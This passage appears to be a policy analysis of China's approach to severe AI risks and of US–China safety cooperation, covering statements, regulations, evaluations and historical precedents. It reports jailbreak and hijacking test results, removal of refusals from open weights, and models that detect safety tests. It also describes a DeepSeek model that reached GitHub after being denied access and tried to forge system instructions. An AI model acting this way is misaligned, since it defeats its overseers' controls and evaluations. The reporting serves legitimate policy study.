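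This is real restraint, but it is recent and mostly concerns hacking, and the companies may only have been preparing for the ban. To judge whether China takes severe risks seriously, it helps to separate what its leaders say, what its rules require and what its developers do. Speeches are the weakest evidence, because they don't commit leaders to act. The same questions apply to the United States, and Beijing could fairly ask them before sharing anything with Washington.

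### What leaders and experts say

Chinese leaders have talked about human control of AI for some years. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in its review of 2024 that Premier Li Qiang had called human control a red line at Davos that January. Xi Jinping went further at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, according to the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He also called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

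Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, commenting in DigiChina's *Forum*, believes Xi's speech was the first time he had publicly applied the phrase "loss of control" to AI specifically. In January he had used it about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also commenting in the *Forum*, pointed out that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it only as a formality. In this speech, Xi made it the second of his four main points.

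It is less clear what Xi meant by control. Arcesati warned that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She saw one hint of a more technical worry in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. But she did not think the speech showed that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intended.

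Xi's first point was to encourage open source. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese leaders know development and security can conflict but insist on having both. That position can justify almost any decision about a particular model.

Chinese experts have spoken more explicitly about severe AI risks than their leaders have, and for longer. Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements from both countries about the most severe dangers in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then used the results to find further keywords, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials, senior academics, people at leading AI companies and others likely to advise policymakers. They used a similar procedure for the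 United States, focusing on policymakers and on testimony to government bodies.

Researchers found people in both countries who worried about systems escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion "will inevitably be catastrophic". Four US senators warned that advanced AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The clearest difference was that Chinese texts also treated politically forbidden content as a security risk.

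The compilation cannot show how common these worries are. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they left out doubters in both countries. They chose what to include by their own judgement, and they say the work was neither systematic nor comprehensive. The compilation does disprove the claim that no prominent person in China thinks about these dangers, but that claim is fairly easy to disprove.

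Later statements are mixed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in late 2025 that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI also reported that in September 2026 China's AI regulator drew attention to both loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

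At the end of that month Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute under the Beijing city government, made the argument to Communist Party officials in Study Times, a newspaper of the Party's main training school. He wrote that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable, and he expected a "Chernobyl moment" if governments kept putting competition first. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, thinks many of these ideas were new to Zeng's readers. He also notes that they conflict with commercial ambitions, since Tang Jie of the developer Z.ai has named superintelligence as the company's goal.

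The White House has moved in the other direction since 2024, so Xi now says more in public about losing control of AI than Trump does. Among developers, American executives say more about it than their Chinese counterparts, and no leading Chinese developer is known to have joined the American executives who called for a slower pace.

### What the rules demand

China requires companies to test consumer AI products before release. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia AI's founder Brian Tse, introduced this requirement as stronger than any in the United States, though roughly equal to what leading American companies already do. The requirement applies only to products offered to the public, so a model used solely inside a company's laboratory can fall outside it, even though a loss of control might well begin there.

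China's 2024 security requirements for AI give providers precise rules on forbidden content but only general advice on severe risks. The requirements, issued by TC260, the committee that writes China's main cybersecurity standards, include a long list of forbidden content, beginning with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. If a user enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day, the provider must suspend the service for that user. For models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, the same document tells providers only to pay close attention and be cautious. Wasil and Durgin quote both the suspension rule and this advice.

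These priorities affect how Chinese models behave. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. One would expect this pattern if developers were mainly trying to satisfy a domestic censor. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of China's official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

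Still, content rules have some side benefits. A company that must test its model, keep records and answer to a regulator has staff and procedures that it could also use to address other dangers, though the regulator would have to ask it to.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, is the best sign that China might act on severe AI risks at home. TC260 and the national computer emergency response team released it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees both. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework sorts risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A powerful model in wide use would deserve stricter treatment than a weak one, a sensible principle that American developers also use in their policies.

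But the framework is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment calls it a useful guide to how Chinese policymakers think and a possible preview of later standards or regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through these updates. Version 3.0 was out by September 2026.

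Regulators have also started to look at AI agents. A 2026 TC260 report proposed eight new standards and dealt mainly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also mentioned limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The security agencies acted faster. After an agent program called OpenClaw became popular that spring, the emergency response team warned that hidden text on web pages could trick the program into leaking data, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide that got more than a million views on one social network (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). These were ordinary security problems, but the episode shows that Chinese agencies can react to a new kind of AI within weeks.

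The proposed export ban is the closest China has come to a binding rule on what a model can do. It would also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". It is debatable whether this is a safety rule. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. A government with that view would want to keep the ability at home rather than remove it. The draft would protect people outside China from some Chinese models, but it would do little to protect a Chinese hospital from an attack launched inside the country.

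**Reporting accidents.** China has mandatory incident reporting, which is one of the things the incident channel needs. Colville writes that rules issued in 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. The rules would probably cover an agent that broke into another company's network, but probably not a model that deceived its developers during a test without damaging anything.

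Outsiders may never hear about either. In August Z.ai opened a public site for software flaws that its GLM models had found, and claimed more than 2,400 of them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* discusses a similar worry that Beijing might close itself off after a major accident, judging by its conduct over COVID-19. Beijing could still alert Washington privately, but Washington would depend on Beijing's willingness to do so.

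American federal law requires less than China's rules do. Colville notes that there is no comprehensive federal duty to disclose AI incidents to the public and that the government's reviews of new models are voluntary. States have filled part of the gap. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. China's compulsory rules are broader, but California's law is more relevant here because it targets catastrophic risks, which China's rules barely cover.

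The US public also learns things that no law requires anyone to reveal, such as the July break-in that Hugging Face disclosed. A Chinese company in the same position would report to the authorities but might not feel free to tell anyone else.

### Promises, frameworks and China's safety association

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of safety commitments. An industry alliance under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, organised the effort. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the commitments closely follow those developers made in Seoul that May.

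The companies repeated the promises at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek was missing from the second round, and no public explanation is known. Its absence may mean little, but DeepSeek was then the Chinese developer that foreigners worried about most.

The most detailed Chinese plan for severe risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote together. It covers dangers that Western researchers would recognise at once, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, and models that deceive the people supervising them. For each danger the framework sets a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line that no model should cross:

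- Below the yellow line, developers may release the model and keep monitoring it.
- Between the lines, they should add safeguards and limit who can use it.
- Above the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

The framework's designers then applied it to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk and found none above a red line. The framework is more than a statement of principle because it sets out in advance which results should make a developer stop. But models have improved a good deal since then, and the laboratory and non-profit that designed the framework cannot force a developer to stop. Tse says Concordia works directly with some Chinese companies on their own frameworks, but how far those companies have committed to any stopping point is not public.

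American developers have made more written safety commitments than Chinese developers. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three leading companies' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards fell short. The policies also allow the companies to update them, so a developer can change its conditions for halting as it gets close to meeting them, and no American law prevents this. In both countries, safety commitments largely depend on companies' willingness to lose money by keeping them.

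The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Its member research institutions run it jointly, and it has no known staff of government inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment judged that its experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, and saw signs in a speech by Xi that they might be influencing the leadership. At the World AI Conference that year, the association hosted the first main session devoted to safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

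There is no public sign that the association tests models under its own name or can order a company to submit one. Bodies such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT do the testing. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026)). The tests covered products ranging from coding models and agents to smartphones. A company worried about its result could presumably choose not to register.

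Chinese evaluators can report unwelcome findings, though. The think tank that ranked loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and reported that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Tse counted about 31 groups in China that had each published several papers on AI safety. China has enough people to staff a real testing institute if the government wants one.

### How Chinese models do in safety tests

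CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), in July 2026. That month it also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The table gives the safety-related results from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Hijacking means planting instructions in an email or document so that an agent works for the attacker.

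| Chinese model | Test | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 | Harmful requests with public jailbreaks | Complied in 95–100% of tests | GPT-5, Opus 4 and others: 5–12% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without jailbreaks | Refused most | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others took the same test |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks in building a working attack on browser software | Never refused | Same models, with their public safeguards on |
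| GLM-5.2 | Sensitive questions in biology | Answered less often than other Chinese models | American models answered much less often |
| GLM-5.2 | Hijacking with 31 public attacks | No successful hijack | Closed American models held out longer against attacks made to order |
| Kimi K3 | 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Finished 1 of 10 attempts; safeguards did not stop it | Best two finished 6 and 7 of 10, with outer safeguards switched off |

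Chinese safeguards seem to have improved between the first test and the second. Almost every jailbreak worked on DeepSeek, while jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The tests covered different companies and were partly different, so the improvement may not be general. Neo Research found that a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6 resisted it, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

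GLM-5.2 refused to help users who stated a criminal purpose, but it built attacks step by step for users who gave it a technical task without mentioning one. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own to compare with CAISI's.

The comparisons with American models have limits. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without the extra filters that a company can put around a model, while the American models in the safeguard tests had theirs. This reflects how people can use an open-weight model, but it doesn't show how safe Z.ai's own service is. In the Kimi K3 test, the testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards, so the test compared only ability and doesn't show that an American model would have refused the attack. The simulated network also had no defenders.

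CAISI is also an American government body, and the government currently has reasons to want Chinese models to look bad. But its reports are detailed enough for others to check much of the work, and the finding on hijacking was favourable to Z.ai.

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, runs a monitoring platform that gives each model a risk index based on its dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards. An early report, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, found that the highest index had risen over a year by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in some areas.

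Concordia's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its indices had risen severalfold, and several models had passed a key threshold. Concordia had just launched a new version of the platform, so a change of method could explain some of the increase. Even so, a Beijing organisation that works with Chinese companies has published results in which American model families did better, which makes the general pattern in CAISI's tests more believable.

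### Open weights and the limits of the evidence

High refusal rates offer little protection when anyone can modify the model. CAISI notes that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its safeguards, however robust. Anthropic demonstrated this on the next version, GLM-5.3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The released model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own, but it refused 6 per cent of the time after Anthropic altered its weights to remove refusals. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants limits on Chinese developers, but the technique is well known and such modified models are easy to find online.

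The decision to publish the weights is therefore the most important safety decision many Chinese developers make. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, and that it used the time to carry out security reviews and warn affected organisations. Z.ai then published the weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the British and American institutes had found that the model's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking. Anthropic, by contrast, has given only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview.

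American companies are divided over open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July defending them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face had used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed models blocked the work. Keeping models closed also did not prevent American laboratories from losing control of their own agents.

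The evidence is thinnest on what happens inside Chinese companies before a release. Colville, who read their technical papers for admissions of trouble, says many of them withhold details of their safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. DeepSeek was the most open, reporting that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training. None of the papers mentions an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside company.

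That silence could mean that Chinese laboratories have had no such accident, that they have not noticed one, or that they have reported it only to the authorities. They may also test more carefully than their publications show. The same doubt applies to American companies, though more outsiders examine their accidents and their staff can speak out more easily.

Published tests of both countries' models have another weakness. A model that can detect when it is being tested, as Neo Research found some Chinese models can, may behave better in the test than it does for customers.

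The restraint Tencent and Moonshot showed in November 2026 will be easier to judge than most of the other evidence. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from a model's training is a good compromise between cost and effect but "not perfect". No known independent test has yet shown how much hacking ability the two companies removed, or how easily a user could train it back in.

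## Does safety cooperation pass on capabilities?

To find out how much hacking ability Tencent and Moonshot removed from their models, a tester would have to get the models to hack as well as they can. The techniques for doing this also help developers get better work out of a model, so an American tester who explained them to Chinese colleagues might help China build stronger AI. Joint projects also put people, code and sometimes secrets within a rival's reach.

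Some safety methods have already made AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which can make it both safer and better at its tasks. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, mainly so that developers can show it is safe. Their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND. These designs are no safer than the old ones, and they are especially useful to developers who are short of computing power, such as Chinese companies under export controls.

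### Four risks in four kinds of work

The scientists behind the Singapore Consensus thought rivals could share some safety research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to work out which kinds. They named four ways in which working with a rival could go wrong:

- The work could advance AI everywhere, including abilities that a government would rather keep to itself or not see built at all.
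- It could help the rival catch up with the leader.
- It could expose secrets outside AI. Researchers who want to estimate the damage from an AI cyberattack, for example, may need to know where a country's networks are weak.
- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of technical work on each of these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures, including company safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is the shared computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table gives all 16 ratings with the main reason for each.

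| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and doesn't improve it | Minimal: partners can check only properties they all know about already | Minimal to moderate: work on chips may require details of sensitive hardware | Minimal to moderate: a rival could build in a way to fake compliance |
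| Protocols | Minimal: partners write down what people already know | Minimal: partners can keep to shared knowledge | Minimal: partners can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states have used standards for their own ends |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help ordinary development | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for itself, but partners might notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe existing national systems | Moderate: a rival could misuse shared computers or plant backdoors |
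| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: tests measure ability, but some testing techniques also raise it | Minimal to moderate: a rival could learn those techniques | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give access to a model, though a rival would struggle to abuse it unnoticed |

Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as the safest area for cooperation, followed by verification. They consider infrastructure and evaluations harder but don't tell governments to avoid them. None of their 16 risk ratings is higher than moderate.

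These ratings are expert judgments that the 22 authors reached by reasoning from examples. They did not count leaks from past projects or measure how much a rival had gained from one, and they did not define how large a risk must be to count as moderate. None of them lists a Chinese institution, and at least one, Yoshua Bengio, regularly takes part in dialogues with Chinese scientists. They left the benefits of each kind of work for others to study, so a low rating means that the work is fairly safe, not necessarily worth doing.

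Several of the low risk ratings also depend on good management. Verification and protocols are rated low-risk partly because the partners can avoid the sensitive parts. This assumes that they will recognise those parts in time and agree on where they begin. Governments have sometimes limited what visitors could learn without relying on the visitors' good intentions. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI inspection would need similar limits, because an inspector who comes to count chips in a data centre will also see how its owners protect it.

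### RAND's line between technical and non-technical work

RAND's simpler advice to American officials is that it is probably safer to avoid technical cooperation and talk about how to manage risk. Its examples of risky technical subjects include RLHF, which can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as American values, and tests of hacking ability, which a developer could use to train a model to hack. The safer subjects it lists are risk management frameworks, red lines for dangerous behaviour, incident reporting, and the experience of setting up and running a safety institute. RAND thinks Americans could also learn from China's practical experience with incident reporting.

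The rule is easy to follow, but it would exclude verification, which is highly technical and which Bucknall and colleagues think is one of the two best areas for cooperation. An official who refused all technical work would also be refusing to develop the tools that could make a binding limit credible. Two of Bucknall's co-authors work at RAND, so the two publications aren't entirely independent, which makes their disagreement on this point more interesting than their agreement on most others.

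Non-technical help can also strengthen a rival. In the 1990s the United States pressed China to set up export controls to stop dangerous goods from reaching other countries, and helped it do so. China has since used that system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The United States shared no weapon designs, and most people would call the original purpose safety. China would probably have built such a system anyway, but American advice presumably improved it.

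RAND also worries that a Chinese military that trusts its AI more may use it in more places, including places where it still isn't reliable enough, just as a driver with better seatbelts and brakes may go faster. RAND accepts that non-technical cooperation could have the same effect. Taken far enough, though, the argument implies that every improvement in the safety of Chinese AI is a danger to Americans. It is more convincing about methods that make a system seem reliable than about methods that show where it fails.

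The usual answer to these worries is that Chinese researchers are skilled and will find most of the same methods themselves. RAND partly agrees but argues that even a lead of a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Much knowledge also crosses the border already. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and that China has been the Americans' main foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017. Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation. How much an official project would add depends largely on what the partners share.

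### One biology test, shared at three depths

Suppose an American institute and a Chinese laboratory agree to compare how they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They could exchange a page of headings or the complete test with its answers. Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices could take either form.

In the most limited form of cooperation, the partners share only the categories they test. Each lists the kinds of help it worries about, such as advice on planning or on laboratory problems, and says how much help it would consider alarming. The Chinese side would learn what Americans fear and perhaps, from what the list omits, what they have forgotten to test. It would learn hardly anything about building a better model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's published framework already covers biological weapons, so the categories themselves would be no surprise.

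This exchange could still be useful, because the partners would find out that they define the danger differently before either relied on the other's word that a model had passed.

At the next level, the testers share their method. The American testers explain whether they remove a model's refusals before testing, which tools they let it use, how many attempts it gets, and whether they compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. The most sensitive part is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their products. A rival who learned a new technique like this while discussing biology could also use it for coding or military planning.

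A developer who knows exactly how a test works can also prepare a model to look harmless in it. But the institutes' network has already published a guide that covers elicitation, so the Chinese side would gain only from what the guide leaves out. The Americans could hold back their newest techniques and share the rest. The two teams might then get different results from the same model without knowing whether the withheld techniques were the reason.

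At the deepest level of cooperation, the partners share the test questions and the results. Good questions about biological weapons come from specialists who know which steps are difficult, and an answer key contains some of what a weapon-maker would need. A rival state may have its own biologists and learn little from it, but a thief who stole the file from either partner could learn a lot. A developer could also train a model on the questions. This could make the model more dangerous or teach it to refuse only those questions, and in either case the test would no longer be fair.

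The results are sensitive for a different reason. They would show the Chinese side which American models have the most biological knowledge and which have safeguards that fail, perhaps before their developers had fixed them. The Americans would learn the same about Chinese models, though they can already download and test the open-weight ones.

Each side can properly check the other's conclusions only at this depth, so the exchange that would build the most trust would also reveal the most. Secure computing environments may partly solve this problem. Bucknall and colleagues mention early versions in which testers can run an evaluation while keeping the test data private. The two sides could then agree on a score without exchanging the questions, but the score would still reveal something about the model.

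The first depth, and the parts of the second that are already public, seem safe enough for a government dialogue. Someone worried about theft should object mainly to the third. Canada's institute has made a similar distinction.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

Supporters of safety cooperation often cite permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A lock on a Soviet weapon also protected Americans because it reduced the chance of an unauthorized launch.

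Accounts differ on why this was possible. Bucknall and colleagues stress that both governments saw the benefit and that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about American weapons. RAND puts more weight on earlier contacts between American and Soviet experts, and thinks the lack of such contacts hindered similar help for China and Pakistan. The first explanation would limit AI cooperation to methods that are easy to separate from the rest of a model. The second is a reason for experts to start meeting now, even if they have nothing to share yet. Both may be true, but neither account shows what Soviet engineers did with the designs.

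Washington also refused such requests. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them, which is another example of the seatbelt problem. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that China asked too. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought back a request for PAL technology from a visit to China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s. The Energy Department turned it down, saying that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. Hecker and his colleagues guessed in 1994 that China might have got help from Russia by then, in which case the refusal had only delayed the locks.

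The comparison with AI is imperfect because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas RLHF changes the model itself and can improve it. The sharing with Moscow also went in only one direction. A leading country can explain a lock without letting the other side's scientists into its laboratories, so the case is a better precedent for publishing a safety method than for joint research.

### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

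The United States and China did try having their nuclear laboratories work together in the 1990s. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, traced the programme to a State Department request in July 1994. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos at the time, says it also grew out of more than a decade of visits. Washington limited the early work to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. The most important joint activity was a week-long demonstration in Beijing, in June 1998, of how to guard and track nuclear material.

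The programme ended after a committee of the House of Representatives, led by the Republican Christopher Cox, accused China of nuclear espionage. The committee first investigated whether American satellite companies had helped Chinese missile development, and later turned to the laboratories. In May 1999 it reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88, a submarine missile warhead, and on six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. China replied that it had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country", the Arms Control Association reported.

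Beijing's denial is hard to accept. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no effect yet on China's deployed weapons. A Stanford assessment by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues was more critical of the Cox Report, concluding that some of its important facts were wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted.

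It is much less clear that the exchanges had anything to do with the theft. The Cox Report suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without proper controls. In *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, Marco Di Capua answered that "elaborate controls" had existed from the start. Hecker, who found those controls stifling, supports him.

The dates also count against the charge. A Chinese informant gave American intelligence the evidence of the theft in 1995, and the programme's joint projects began in 1997, so the information cannot have leaked through those projects. The dates don't rule out a leak during the earlier visits. Prosecutors never charged Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the investigation, with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker says nobody has proven the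 accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, but he was the laboratory's director for much of that period and has an obvious interest in the answer.

Hecker's own account supports the worry about capabilities better than the Cox Report's claims about the exchanges do. Hecker believes Chinese scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans organised research, trained people and kept a weapons laboratory scientifically strong. He thinks China later rebuilt its weapons institute on the American model. If he is right, Chinese visitors learned something valuable legally, and no rule about classified documents would have prevented it. RAND's list of safe subjects includes lessons on how to run a safety institute, which is the same general kind of knowledge, although helping a rival build a testing body is far less alarming than helping it build a weapons laboratory.

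The Americans learned a good deal too. American visitors gathered information on the rock and depth of Chinese test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. Hecker considers the access extraordinary. The United States lost most of it after 1999, when China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories and American officials also discouraged contact.

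An attempt to restart the exchanges in the mid-2000s failed over the same question of who had gained. A Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Officials in George W. Bush's administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". American laboratories resumed working with China's civilian nuclear institute, but the weapons scientists mostly stayed away, so help with security reached the weapons sites only indirectly, if at all. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still proposing to resume the exchanges with less sensitive subjects, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

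AI differs from this case in ways that support both sides of the argument. The nuclear secrets belonged to governments, which could keep visitors out of classified areas. Private companies hold most of the secrets of frontier AI, and a thief can copy code in minutes, so an AI exchange would be harder to secure. But China's nuclear weapons program was far behind America's in the 1990s, with about 45 tests in its history compared with 1,054 American ones. Its AI developers are much closer to the Americans, so they have less to learn from a visit.

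AI cooperation faces much the same political danger as nuclear cooperation did. A spy scandal ended the nuclear programme, though nobody has shown that the programme caused it. If a Chinese company is ever found with a stolen American model, critics will blame any AI cooperation under way at the time, and officials will need a record of exactly what they shared and when.

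## Can promises between the two governments be trusted or checked?

The closest precedent for a promise about AI is the two governments' agreement on hacking. On 25 September 2015, during his state visit to Washington, Xi agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. Hackers, like AI developers, work mostly out of sight and on private networks, but outsiders could partly measure hacking after the agreement.

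### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The agreement covered only theft for commercial gain, so each government could go on spying on the other's armed forces. American officials said that they did not steal secrets for American companies anyway, so Washington gave up little. The White House fact sheet, excerpted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, also promised timely answers when either government asked for help against malicious activity. Officials were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. These reviews gave neither government a way to check whether the theft had stopped.

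The best public measurement is *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the American security company FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. More than 70 of the break-ins were active in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters reported in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

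But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye suggested three other causes:

- Xi was bringing military hackers under tighter central control, and his anti-corruption campaign was punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends.
- Public reports had exposed Chinese hacking units.
- The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and news reports in August and September 2015 said that it was preparing sanctions.

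Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, wrote that FireEye's figures did not prove the deal was working. Some Obama officials took the decline as proof that their own approach had worked, according to MIT Technology Review.

The monthly figures fit both views. Intrusions fell by a little under half before the summer of 2015, and then by almost 90 per cent in the ten months that included the summit. The promise may have sped up a decline that had already begun. But the threat of sanctions came in the same few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects. FireEye also thought Beijing might have held its hackers back just before Xi's visit to avoid embarrassment.

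The count is also an imperfect measure of whether China kept its word. FireEye could see only what its own sources showed, so the count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. Some break-ins may not have violated the agreement, which forbade stealing navigation software, for example, to help a company but not to help an air force. Lawfare, a law and security site, compared the decline in FireEye's chart with FireEye's own list of later intrusions at American technology and healthcare companies. Thirteen of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan after the agreement.

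In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone "well beyond the bounds" of the deal. He also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. Bloomberg reported that he thought China's behaviour had worsened over the previous year.

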